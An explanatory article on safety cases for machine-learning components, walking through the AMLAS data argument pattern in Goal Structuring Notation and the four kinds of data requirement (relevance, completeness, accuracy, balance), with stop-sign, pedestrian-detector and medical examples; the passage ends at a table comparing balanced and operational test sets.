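# Safety arguments for machine-learning data and the justification of data requirements

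## Safety cases, machine-learning components and the role of data

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety standards and regulations require safety cases in industries such as nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control. Engineers now also write them for systems that contain a machine-learning (ML) component, such as the pedestrian detector in a car. Because an ML component's behaviour comes from data and is not programmed line by line, its safety case needs a data argument, which claims that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, gives the best-known method for building a data argument, as one stage of a six-stage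 process.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case supports a top-level claim about the system with evidence such as test results, analyses and records of decisions. The argument links the evidence to that claim through smaller claims, each supported by other claims or by evidence. The top-level claim always states the conditions under which it holds. A detector that is safe on a motorway in daylight may be dangerous in a village at night, so nobody could support a claim of safety that did not specify the environment.

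Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. AMLAS uses the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at York in the early 1990s and has a public definition in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). (SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community interest company.) Five of its symbols are enough to read a data argument:

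- A **goal**, drawn as a rectangle, holds one claim, written as a sentence that could be true or false.
- A **strategy**, a parallelogram, describes the reasoning by which smaller goals support a larger one.
- A **solution**, a circle, points to an item of evidence such as a test report. Despite its name it makes no claim of its own.
- A **context** cites a document or definition that limits what a goal or strategy means, for example the description of the operating environment. It covers everything below the point where the author attaches it.
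- A **justification**, an oval marked J, gives the author's reason for a particular goal or strategy and covers that element only.

There is also an assumption, an oval marked A, for a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that GSN only documents an argument and does not establish its truth, so a complete and tidy diagram can still be wrong. But the diagram lets a sceptical reader find weak points in the argument. For example, the group's sample diagram assigns a demanding safety integrity level (a grade of required rigour) to a primary protection system and a lower one to its backup. A reviewer can point to that box and ask who chose those levels and why.

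Safety cases share much of their structure, so engineers save the common parts as an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks in curly brackets. They instantiate the pattern by filling the blanks with facts about a particular system. The top goal of the first AMLAS pattern reads "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". In the journal version of the method, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) replace the bracket with "The object detection component" for a self-driving car, and suggest filling one of the attached contexts with the title of a specific system and architecture report. Filling the blanks is clerical, but deciding whether the pattern suits the system at all takes judgement. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be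 dangerous, and the GSN working group wants every pattern to include a written account of when it applies.

### Examples in place of specifications

AMLAS deals mainly with supervised learning. Developers collect *n* examples, each a pair (*x*, *y*) of an input and its correct answer, or label. They assume that an unknown function *f* produced the labels, so that *y* = *f*(*x*), and look for a function *h* that approximates *f*. To find *h*, they define a loss, which measures how far the outputs of *h* are from the labels, and have a computer adjust the parameters of *h* to make the loss small. For a road-sign detector, *x* is a video frame and *y* is a set of named boxes around the objects in it. Developers want *h* to generalise, which means giving good answers on frames outside the collected examples.

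Machine learning (ML) removes the low-level requirements on which safety engineers have long relied. In ordinary safety software, engineers begin with high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and refine them into low-level requirements, which tell a programmer how to do it, often in pseudo-code or formulae. The programmer codes from these, and a reviewer can trace the code back through them to the system's safety requirements. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, compared that practice with ML. They judged that ML developers could adequately satisfy only two of five accepted principles of software safety: identifying safety requirements at system level, and matching the level of confidence to the level of risk. The other three are keeping the intent of requirements intact as engineers refine them, showing that the implementation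 satisfies them, and catching hazards that the software itself introduces.

Nobody can write the low-level requirements (LLR) for "looks like a stop sign". Banks and Ashmore add that if somebody could write down the exact behaviour, ML would arguably be the wrong tool for a safety application. They propose treating the training data as "an abstract form of the LLR".

They illustrate this with a fictional drone that must recognise when it has landed on an unprepared strip, where the usual switch on the wheels is not feasible. It is easy to write the high-level requirement that the system classify the aircraft as in the air, on approach, landing or landed, using two accelerations, a height and an airspeed. The rule for which readings amount to "landing" comes from labelled recordings of flights rather than from an engineer. Data can be a poor specification, just as a document can. A very smooth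 touchdown in the wet, labelled "landing", may produce low accelerations and a falsely high altimeter reading, much like those recorded in flight. A careful reviewer would have a fair chance of spotting such a contradiction between two clauses of a requirements document, but it is harder to find in a data set, where it is only a few rows among a great many.

To find such faults systematically, Banks and Ashmore worked out what each check that DO-178C, the main software safety document for aircraft, applies to low-level requirements would mean for data. They list nine matters on which an assurer needs confidence, as a bare minimum. For instance, the data should match the intent of the high-level requirements, be free of bias, be self-consistent and cover sensor failures as well as normal operation. Their short position paper uses an invented example, so it shows how the checks might apply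 to data but does not establish whether data that pass them produce a safer model.

The analogy is also loose. Pseudo-code leaves a programmer little freedom, whereas one data set can yield many different models, because behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm and the structure of the network. Hawkins and colleagues note that leaving requirements implicit in the data is part of the attraction of ML, but dangerous events are rare, and a data set that merely reflects ordinary operation will contain little information about them. Developers still have to show that the system controls those risks, so AMLAS puts explicit requirements above the data rather than treating the data as the only specification.

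### From a road hazard to a data requirement

Paterson and colleagues use stop signs, with illustrative figures, to show how a system safety requirement is turned into requirements for a detector. The system safety requirement is that the car obeys traffic signs, since missing a stop sign could lead to a collision. Safety engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this by the number of stop signs the car is expected to meet in that distance to get a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so the software that decides whether to brake has several chances, and the frame rate helps determine how many frames the detector must get right. The car's maximum speed and its braking in poor conditions determine how far away detection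 must begin.

This leads to a requirement that the component correctly detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames where one exists within 80 metres. Two related requirements limit the probability of a false detection to less than 1% in each frame and the error in the sign's position to 1.2 metres. All three would also apply to a detector built without machine learning.

An ML safety requirement turns this into a measurable requirement on the model, and AMLAS requires at least two kinds, one for performance and one for robustness. In the example, the performance requirement is that the model reach a mean average precision of 0.90 on stop signs. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for missed signs, false alarms and the placement of the boxes. The robustness requirement is that the model keep that score across stated dimensions of variation, which are the features of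 the environment that will change during use. The example has six: rain, fog and glare, with four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage, with three levels each.

Converting percentages and metres into a single threshold of 0.90 is the weakest step in the chain. A detector that found 90% of stop signs, placed every box perfectly and never raised a false alarm would score about 0.90 but still fail the 95% requirement. The safety argument therefore seems to depend heavily on developers showing that the chosen threshold satisfies all three component requirements, as Paterson and colleagues oblige them to do. They name expert review and simulation as the common ways of validating ML safety requirements.

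The data requirement comes last. It states a property that the data sets must have so that developers can build and check a model that meets the ML safety requirements. AMLAS expects requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the stop-sign detector, the completeness requirement is that the data include samples for each viable combination of the six features. The features' levels give 1,728 combinations before impossible ones are excluded. The company can explain to an auditor why it paid for pictures of damaged signs in heavy rain by tracing the need for them back through the robustness requirement to the collision at the junction.

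### Development, internal test and verification data

AMLAS calls for three separate data sets. Developers build the model from the **development data**, which include what ML practitioners call training data and validation data. They try out candidate models on the **internal test data**, which they have not used for building. The **verification data** stay out of their sight, and the model meets them only after the development team has declared it fit for release. (The word "validation" causes confusion here. Validation data help developers to tune a model, while data validation, in AMLAS, means checking the data sets against the data requirements.)

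Hawkins and colleagues give a technical reason for keeping the verification data secret from developers, who can add any single sample to the training set and find a model that handles it. Suppose the verification data contain a stop sign half hidden by a branch in fog, and the developers learn that their model misses it. They can add that picture to the training set, retrain and pass. The new model may still miss the next half-hidden sign in fog, because it has learned the answer for one picture rather than how to handle that class of situations. Passing on that picture is then no evidence of how the model will handle pictures it has not seen.

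The people who collect verification data also have a different job, which is to look for realistic ways to make the model fail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car using high beam in fog on a rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. The car is meant to be able to operate in these conditions, but a data set representing normal driving would be unlikely to include them. How strictly to separate the two groups depends on how critical the model is. Taking the data from different hospitals, for example, may be enough when the risk is modest, but a greater risk may require verification engineers from another team or organisation.

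### AMLAS and its reach

Colin Paterson first presented AMLAS at a workshop in New York in February 2020, and the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021) announced the published guidance a year later. Its authors are Richard Hawkins, Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli. Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university funded the work. Hawkins said at the launch that the team had found no clear and detailed assurance process to run alongside ML development. Each of the six stages ends with an argument pattern for the engineers to instantiate:

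1. **Safety assurance scoping.** Engineers decide which system safety requirements fall on the ML component, and in what environment.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate these into performance and robustness requirements for the model and check that nothing important got lost.
3. **Data management.** They write data requirements, generate the three data sets and check the sets against the requirements.
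4. **Model learning.** Developers train candidate models, test them on the internal test data and choose one, logging their reasons.
5. **Model verification.** Engineers working independently of the developers test the chosen model on the verification data and, where feasible, prove some of its properties mathematically.
6. **Model deployment.** Engineers integrate the model into the real system, test it there and arrange to monitor it in use.

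The order is not strict. If the model fails verification in fog, the team may go back to stage 3 for more foggy pictures, or to stage 2 to reconsider the requirement.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, York's current page on the method, lists published applications to a satellite system that detects wildfires, automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, and the AI Clinician, which recommends doses for patients with sepsis. The wildfire work concerned a simulated mission. AMLAS has also been applied to a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer that is in clinical use. Paterson and colleagues report that deploying this system exposed a hazard the designers had not identified, in which the system classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue, and that the team had to reopen its hazard analysis.

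Health services and standards groups have also taken up the method. In a project with NHS Digital, then the English health service's technology body, researchers at the University of York concluded that AMLAS aligned closely with practice and that healthcare needed a supplement to it rather than a separate method. NHS Digital then issued *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023. Guidance on autonomous systems from the SCSC maps its objectives to those of AMLAS. This is good evidence that engineers can use the method, but much weaker evidence that systems built with it are safer. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability", and they list how to justify the desired properties of data from a safety perspective as an open question.

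Paterson and colleagues intend the method for conventional ML, such as neural networks that classify images, and exclude generative models, including large language models. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error technique behind the AI Clinician, is also outside the main focus, and they say it needs further adaptation. York's research on frontier AI in self-driving cars is funded separately, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2025 news* (2025).

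## The structure of the data argument

By the end of the data management stage of AMLAS, engineers have a list of data requirements, a report justifying them, three data sets, a log of how they made the sets, and the results of checking the sets. The data argument pattern arranges these items under a single claim so a reviewer can see what each one supports. Hawkins and colleagues label every element with letters for its type (G for goal, S for strategy, Sn for solution, C for context, J for justification) and a number starting with 3, for the third stage.

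### From the top claim to the evidence

The top claim, G3.1, is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. Three contexts, C3.1 to C3.3, specify the development, verification and internal test sets it covers. If the team later adds foggy pictures to the development data, the claim is about a different set and needs new support.

"Sufficient" is too vague to check directly. Strategy S3.1 makes it checkable by referring to the data requirements, given as context C3.4. The engineers then have to show that the requirements are good enough and that the data meet them.

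The sufficiency claim, G3.2, is that the data requirements make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements. It is supported by a single solution, Sn3.1, the justification report explaining why the engineers chose these requirements.

The satisfaction claim, G3.3, is that the data sets meet the data requirements. A further strategy, S3.2, divides it by kind of requirement:

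- G3.4 covers relevance, or how closely the data match the intended operating environment.
- G3.5 covers completeness, or how much of the variation in that environment the data include.
- G3.6 covers accuracy, which is often a matter of whether the labels are right.
- G3.7 covers balance, or how the samples divide among classes and conditions.

Each of these four claims has its own solution, Sn3.2 to Sn3.5, containing the data validation results for that kind of requirement. The sufficiency claim has no such breakdown, although it is probably harder to support, since counting the images of heavy rain in a dataset is easier than showing that the requirements should specify heavy rain.

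The data generation log is context for G3.3 (C3.5), not a solution. Hawkins and colleagues point out that many data sets could meet the same requirements. In the log, the team explains how it arrived at these particular sets, and the validation results are the evidence that the sets meet the requirements.

The last element, J3.1, gives the author's reason for using these kinds of requirement. It belongs to S3.2, so formally it defends only the division of the satisfaction claim into four. That step needs very little defence, because it works as long as every data requirement falls under one of the four headings. The bigger question is whether the four headings cover everything that matters for safety, which bears on the sufficiency claim. Suppose a detector's safety also depends on nobody having tampered with the training pictures, but the team wrote no requirement about tampering because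 none of the headings brought it to mind. The data could meet every requirement on the list, which would make G3.3 true, but G3.2 would be false because the list is incomplete. A team would therefore do well to defend its choice of kinds in the justification report as well as in J3.1. Nothing in AMLAS stops a team from adding a fifth kind.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Without the diagram, the argument runs as follows:

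1. The data sets meet every relevance requirement (G3.4).
2. The data sets meet every completeness requirement (G3.5).
3. The data sets meet every accuracy requirement (G3.6).
4. The data sets meet every balance requirement (G3.7).
5. Every data requirement is of one of these four kinds (the part of J3.1 that the next step needs).
6. Therefore the data sets meet the data requirements (G3.3, from 1 to 5).
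7. The data requirements are good enough to make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements (G3.2).
8. Therefore the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient (G3.1, from 6 and 7).

Line 6 follows strictly from lines 1 to 5. Lines 1 to 4 and line 7 rest on evidence, so they can only be probable, and the conclusion can be no more certain than they are.

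The step to line 8 has a gap. Line 8 covers the data for both developing and verifying the model, but line 7 covers only the development data. A team with excellent training pictures but only twenty verification pictures could correctly claim line 7, even though its verification data would be insufficient. The verification data therefore need support in two places, and AMLAS adds a separate claim in the model verification stage, G5.9, that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of each ML safety requirement in the operating context.

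Lines 2 and 4 present a related difficulty. Hawkins and colleagues want all three data sets to satisfy the data requirements, but Paterson and colleagues write that verification data need not be balanced or complete, since they should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases. The two positions are compatible if the engineers write separate requirements for each data set. For example, the development data might need equal numbers of clear and foggy scenes, and the verification data mostly foggy ones. Lines 1 to 4 then mean that each data set meets the requirements that apply to it.

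### One requirement worked through

For an object detector on a vehicle, Hawkins and colleagues offer the relevance requirement that each sample assume a sensor position representative of the one on the vehicle. Its purpose is to keep out pictures from very high or very low viewpoints, such as aerial photographs. Suppose that a company is building a pedestrian detector for a car whose camera sits 1.3 metres above the road, and that its engineers take "representative" to mean between 1.1 and 1.5 metres. With these invented figures, the pattern might look like this:

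| Element | Content for the camera-position requirement |
|---|---|
| G3.1, top claim | The data used to develop and verify the pedestrian detector are sufficient. |
| C3.1 to C3.3, data sets | The name and version of the development, verification and internal test sets |
| C3.4, data requirements | Every picture comes from a camera between 1.1 and 1.5 metres above the road. |
| G3.2, sufficiency claim | This requirement, with the others on the list, makes a suitable detector possible. |
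| Sn3.1, justification report | A trial in which changing the camera height within this range made little difference to detection, and an expert review of the trial |
| G3.3, satisfaction claim | The pictures meet the requirement. |
| C3.5, data generation log | An entry recording that the team filmed from a test car with its camera at 1.4 metres, and why it accepted the difference |
| J3.1, justification | Why relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance are the right kinds of requirement for this detector |
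| G3.4, relevance claim | The pictures meet the relevance requirements. |
| Sn3.2, relevance results | A comparison of every picture's recorded camera height with the permitted range, and a note that the team removed 300 pictures filmed from a lorry |

G3.5 to G3.7 have nothing to cover until the team writes requirements of those kinds. The satisfaction claim can still be true, because the team can check camera height without knowing what else is on the list. But the sufficiency claim is about the list as a whole, and camera height alone cannot support it, since every picture might show an empty road at noon. The team would also need a completeness requirement like the one Hawkins and colleagues give, that the data include samples from all times of day and in sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting.

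### When one of the two claims is missing

If the company's requirement had allowed any camera mounted on a road vehicle, the lorry pictures would have passed the check. The log could have been complete and the validation results without errors, while the detector learned what pedestrians look like from a lorry's cab. More checking would not have exposed the mistake, because the checks only compare the data with the requirement.

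A medical case that Hawkins and colleagues discuss shows how this might happen. DeepMind built a model for detecting acute kidney failure and reported very strong results, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. Because the model was meant for patients of both sexes, Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the developers should have explicitly required gender balance. A reviewer working from a list without that requirement would have found nothing wrong.

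The opposite failure is a sound requirement that the data do not meet. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, the detector is for British roads, and one data requirement is that the pictures show only road signs found there. But the pictures come from Germany, so the team has to find and remove those with signs not used in Britain. It should then check completeness and balance again, because the removals may leave too few pictures of some kinds of sign or weather.

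In a middle case, the data fall short of the requirements and the team excuses the shortfall. Hawkins and colleagues allow this if the validation results include a justification. Their example is a young child crossing in front of a fast-moving car, which is a safety concern but not a scene that anyone can practicably collect. Even a reasonable excuse affects both claims, because the team defended its requirements assuming the data would meet them, and the data now meet only a weaker set. Unless the team can show that the weaker set is also good enough, its defense of the original requirements does not cover these data. It seems safest to rewrite the requirement and defend the new version in the justification report.

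### A claim about what is possible

The sufficiency claim, G3.2, is only that the data requirements make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues write that the data alone cannot guarantee this outcome, since developers still have to find a suitable model.

A claim that something is possible is hard to refute by experiment. If the developers cannot create a model that passes on the internal test data, they cannot tell from that failure alone whether the data is inadequate, the required performance is unachievable, or they have not found the right network.

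Success is more informative than failure, because one model that satisfies the ML safety requirements proves that such a model was possible. The justification report is still needed after a model passes its tests, because the result is only as trustworthy as the test data, and the data argument gives the reasons to trust those data. The report is most useful before training begins, when no model exists and the company is deciding which pictures to pay for.

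### The assurance claim point

The data argument is separate from the main line of the safety argument. In the stage 2 pattern, claim G2.2 is that the model satisfies the ML safety requirements. Claims about performance and robustness support G2.2, and the verification results support those claims. The data appear beside G2.2 as a context, C2.3. A small black square on the line joining the two, called an assurance claim point, marks where the reader needs further reasons for confidence, which the data argument provides.

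Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues thought safety cases were mixing explanations of how a system controls its hazards with explanations of why anyone should trust the evidence for that. Arguments that combined the two tended to be large and rambling, which made weaknesses easy to overlook. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011) therefore proposed keeping in the safety argument only what plays a direct part in controlling a hazard. Everything else goes into a separate confidence argument, and claim points show where the two arguments connect.

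A claim point can mark any of three assertions: that a group of smaller claims is enough to support a larger one, that a context is appropriate, or that an item of evidence is good enough for its claim. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues illustrate these with a hypothetical insulin pump. Its safety argument contains a list of credible hazards, such as too much insulin or an electric shock, and a claim for each that the design deals with it. A claim point on the list means that the argument also needs reasons to believe the list is complete and correct. If the list omitted infection, the pump could be unsafe even if every claim about the other hazards were true.

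The training and test data play a similar part in AMLAS. A weak data argument gives a reviewer less reason to believe test results showing that a pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements, but it does not show that the detector fails them. The detector could miss half the pedestrians it encounters even if every claim in the data argument were true. Only testing and, where feasible, mathematical proof can show whether the detector is good enough.

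Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues wanted the author of a confidence argument to give grounds for the assertion, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, which they call assurance deficits, and show that those gaps are tolerable. The AMLAS data pattern has boxes for the grounds but none for the gaps. The 2021 AMLAS guidance still says the data argument should state assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties, so engineers have to put these in the supporting reports or add their own claims.

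The 2011 paper gives two ways to argue that a gap is tolerable. If the labels on distant pedestrians are doubtful, for example, the team could recheck a random sample and show that serious errors are unlikely. Or it could show that the rest of the safety argument hardly depends on those labels, perhaps because the car never brakes for anything so far away.

AMLAS used claim points before they became part of the public notation. They entered GSN with version 3, according to the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (May 2021), which is dated three months after the AMLAS guidance. Version 3 also added symbols for disagreement. A reviewer who thinks the kidney model needed a requirement on gender can now draw that objection as a dashed arrow pointing at the sufficiency claim. If the objection succeeds, a cross goes through the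 claim. The club's working group links these symbols to earlier criticism of bias in safety cases.

### How the pattern developed

In 2020, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues at York built on a pattern that four of them had published a year earlier for models that help to diagnose retinal disease. The 2019 paper had established that any claim about a model's performance needs confidence arguments to support it, but had discussed those arguments only briefly. The 2020 paper, *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, supplied a pattern for them.

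The argument's main claim is that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements in the defined operating context. Six claim points accompany it, covering the operating environment, the safety requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification evidence. All six follow one general template, in which the argument's author lists the properties an item should have and shows which activities ensured each one. For data, the properties are relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy, which Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson identified in a 2019 literature survey.

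In one example from Picardi and colleagues, a component must identify medical conditions from scans taken in British hospitals. The data requirement is that scans come from all four models of MRI machine used there, and the evidence is that the training set contains scans from all four. This shows that the data met the requirement, but the template has no separate claim under which a reviewer could ask whether machine model was the right thing to specify, or whether the patients' ages mattered too. Another example requires "sufficient samples" of pedestrians pushing bicycles, because such pedestrians had caused failures before. The evidence is an analysis showing that they are not under-represented, but this does not establish how many samples would be sufficient.

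The same paper does separate the two questions for the model. In its sample argument about whether people can interpret the model, one claim is that the interpretability requirements are correctly specified and another is that the model meets them. The 2021 AMLAS guidance has a similar pair of claims for data, G3.2 and G3.3. In 2020 the engineers argued that their activities had made the data complete, whereas in 2021 they argue that the data meet a written completeness requirement and that the written requirements are good enough. An outsider can check the data against a written requirement without having watched the team work.

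Paterson and colleagues keep this structure in the 2025 journal version and apply it to stop signs, but some labels in their diagram differ from the 2021 version. They label the sufficiency claim G2.2 and the satisfaction claim G2.3, although the stage 2 pattern already uses both labels for other claims, and they label J3.1 as J2.2. The 2021 text also contains an error. It attributes the justification report to Activity 4, the validation of the ML safety requirements, instead of Activity 6, in which engineers define the data requirements.

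## Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

AMLAS sorts data requirements into four kinds, named with ordinary words that have technical meanings, so a team that relies on the ordinary meanings can easily check the wrong thing. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) drew the definitions from a survey of more than two decades of research. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) then applied them to a car approaching a crossing on a British road in daylight. The researchers, from Bosch and the University of York, wrote 14 data requirements. Some are ready to use, but others are so loose that almost any data set would meet them.

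### The four definitions

Relevance concerns the overlap between the data and the desired behaviour in the intended operating domain. In AMLAS, a relevance requirement specifies how closely the data must match that domain. Gauerhof and colleagues require every crossing in the pictures to be of a type found on UK roads. This requirement is well formed because anyone with a list of UK crossing types can accept or reject each picture. They also require the pedestrians to be of a type that may use crossings on UK roads, but this seems to exclude no one.

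Completeness concerns how well the samples cover the possible inputs, including whether suitable combinations of features are present. AMLAS ties it to measurable dimensions of the operating domain. The stop-sign detector's requirement is well formed. It calls for samples of each viable combination of six features with stated levels. But all five of Gauerhof and colleagues' completeness requirements refer to a "sufficient range" of things such as environmental factors or distances from the crossing. They stress that engineers must list the scope of these variables explicitly, so the phrase is perhaps a placeholder. Until the scope is listed, two reviewers could disagree about whether the same images meet the requirement.

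A precise requirement can be bad too. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the data for a model that predicts the life expectancy of patients with liver failure should include, as a minimum, patients with bilirubin levels from 5.13 to 32.49. Bilirubin, a pigment that the liver clears from the blood, builds up when the liver fails. These figures appear to be the normal range, so a data set could meet the requirement without containing any of the sickest patients.

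Accuracy concerns how measurement and similar activities affect the way samples reflect the operating domain. Ashmore and colleagues include sensor errors, wrong labels, faults in the collection software and poor version control. One well-formed requirement from Gauerhof and colleagues is that a pedestrian's bounding box be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. Their requirement that all pedestrians be "correctly labelled" is badly formed because it leaves "correctly" undefined and permits no errors.

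Hawkins and colleagues apply the same 10% limit to the labels and, as an ML safety requirement, to the boxes that the model produces. A model that perfectly reproduced labels that were 10% too large would already be at its limit, so the limit for labels should presumably be tighter than the limit for the model.

Balance concerns the distribution of features in the data set. For a classifier, the main consideration is the number of samples in each class. In the stop-sign example, a well-formed balance requirement is that the data set contains an equal number of samples for each road sign in the Highway Code. Gauerhof and colleagues require "comparable representation" of each relevant class and feature, but they don't specify which features are relevant or how much representation can differ and still be comparable.

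### Telling relevance from completeness

A data set is relevant if each sample belongs to the intended use, and complete if the samples together cover that use. Hawkins and colleagues' sample requirements for relevance both begin "Each data sample shall". A relevant data set therefore stays relevant when pictures are deleted, even if none remain, and a complete one stays complete when pictures are added.

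People who write requirements sometimes confuse relevance with completeness. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) give a sample requirement from their work at Qualcomm: the data shall include annotated pedestrians whose occlusion (the share of the body hidden from view) does not exceed 70%. The word "include" suggests completeness, meaning that the data should cover every level of occlusion up to 70%. But the pass criterion checks each annotation separately and rejects those above 70%, so a data set in which every pedestrian was in full view would pass. A team worried about half-hidden pedestrians would need another requirement, such as at least 500 pedestrians in each 10% band of occlusion.

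*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) builds a safety argument for a car that parks itself. It defines completeness as the extent to which the data cover the scenarios that matter for safety, but measures it by dividing the number of times relevant scenarios appear by the total number of samples. This formula is closer to a measure of relevance, because a thousand pictures of one relevant scenario would score 1, the maximum.

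AMLAS is not entirely consistent about the distinction between relevance and completeness either. In their guidance on checking relevance, Hawkins and colleagues want images for a European pedestrian detector to include the types of road furniture found in the countries of deployment. This involves both properties, because images with American fire hydrants would fail on relevance, while a dataset with no images from Portugal would be incomplete. Checking both properties matters more than which heading each check goes under.

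### Telling completeness from balance

According to Ashmore and colleagues, engineers judge completeness from outside the data set, by comparing it with the domain in which the system will operate, and balance from inside, by treating the data set as an abstract collection and counting what is in it.

One of the survey's examples of incompleteness is a set of animal pictures in which the background correlates with the type of animal. Suppose the set has 1,000 wolves, all on snow, and 1,000 dogs, all on grass. It has equal numbers of each animal and each background, but two of the four combinations are missing. A model could classify every picture in the set correctly by recognising snow, and then misclassify a husky on snow as a wolf. Adding ten wolves on grass and ten dogs on snow would cover all four combinations, but the backgrounds within each class would still be heavily unbalanced.

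Anyone can count the samples in each class, but choosing what to count takes knowledge of the domain. The kidney model's mostly male data were unbalanced only because the model was also meant for women. If it had been meant only for men, the women's records would have been irrelevant. Ashmore and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model should work for people of all ages but nearly all the data come from people between 20 and 40, as can easily happen when volunteers supply the data. Such an imbalance is easy to detect, but they list its effect on the model and how to correct for it as open problems.

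### Four input spaces

A claim of completeness has to specify what the data should cover. Ashmore and colleagues define four sets of inputs:

- The **input domain**, *I*, contains every input that the model can accept. If the model takes grey pictures of 256 by 256 pixels in 256 shades, *I* contains 256^65,536 pictures, a number with nearly 158,000 digits. Almost all of them look like static.
- The **operational domain**, *O*, contains the inputs that the model may receive when people use the system as intended.
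- The **failure domain**, *F*, contains the inputs that the model may receive when something else in the system fails.
- The **adversarial domain**, *A*, contains the inputs that the model may receive from an attacker, including pictures with small changes that cause a wrong classification.

*O*, *F* and *A* are all subsets of *I*. Ashmore and colleagues place a fly on the camera lens in *O*, because it is an effect of the environment, and a cracked lens in *F*, because the crack is a state of the system. A fly and a crack might leave similar dark marks on a picture, so the pixels alone may not show which subset an input belongs to. The distinction is useful because engineers learn about flies by studying the environment, and about cracks by checking the system's architecture for what could fail. If the architecture also discards pictures from a camera that fails its built-in test, the model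 need not learn to handle them.

No dataset can cover all of *I*, but engineers can search it for large regions without samples. When an operational input falls in the middle of such a region, the system should generally detect that the model has no training data there. *O* is a tiny, irregularly shaped part of *I*, and Ashmore and colleagues regard measuring completeness across *O* as an open problem.

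For *F*, collecting enough real examples is usually too expensive or dangerous, so most have to be artificial. The team also has to decide which failures are credible. Banks and Ashmore suggest training their landing drone, which has four inputs, on cases where one input fails, such as the altimeter reading 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing. They consider it unreasonable to expect the drone to cope with three inputs failing together. For *A*, developers can try the known methods of attack, but unknown methods remain untested.

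Because AMLAS refers to dimensions of the operating domain, a team that follows its wording literally will write completeness requirements only for *O*. Gauerhof and colleagues also require a range of examples showing the effects of identified system failures, which belong to *F*, but none of their 14 requirements deals with *A*.

### Hard cases

Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Two labellers could agree on every fact about the picture and still choose different labels, so the team building the dataset has to make a rule, preferably with the hazard in mind. If the car's software predicts that cyclists will move faster than walkers, "cyclist" may be the safer label for someone who could start riding at any moment. A label is then accurate if it follows the rule, and whether the rule is a good one is part of the sufficiency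 claim.

How experts settle such disagreements can make a large difference. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal disease in which three specialists labelled the cases. The same model's errors fell by 30% when the specialists resolved their disagreements by adjudication instead of majority vote.

It can be hard to decide where to draw the box around a half-hidden pedestrian. Suppose a parked van hides half of a person who is 50 centimetres wide. A labeller could box only the visible half or estimate the outline of the whole body. Gauerhof and colleagues require the box to include the entire pedestrian, which favours the estimate. Hawkins and colleagues start from a safety requirement that the model place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, and they would have labellers record the part of the person nearest the roadway. This makes sense because the car would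 probably hit that part first. But if the van hides that side, the labeller has to guess where it is. Boxing only the visible half would put the edge 25 centimetres out, so the labelling error alone would use up half the tolerance.

Developers can alter a picture so that a person still classifies it correctly but a trained model confidently gets it wrong. Ashmore and colleagues write that including such pictures in training, with the right labels, can increase the data's relevance by reducing misclassification, even though the pictures are highly unlikely to occur in use. Their definition of relevance allows this because it refers to desired behaviour. A relevance test applied to each sample separately would reject them.

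On this reading, anything that improves the model is relevant, so nobody can judge relevance until after training, when the company has already paid for the data. It seems better to apply the sample-by-sample test to collected pictures and to justify the artificial ones separately, as coverage of *A* or as support for a particular robustness requirement. Verification data need a stricter rule, because the failures they expose should be realistic.

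### Conflicts between the kinds

Unless the classes are equally common in the world, a data set cannot have both equal class sizes and the frequencies met in operation. The choice can change the apparent quality of a detector a great deal. Take invented figures in which one camera frame in 100 contains a pedestrian, and a detector misses 2% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 2% of empty frames. The same detector then gives very different results on two test sets:

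| | Balanced test set | Frames from operation |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a pedestrian | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Empty frames | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Correct alarms | 980 | 980 |
| False alarms | 20 | 1,980 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 98% | 33% |

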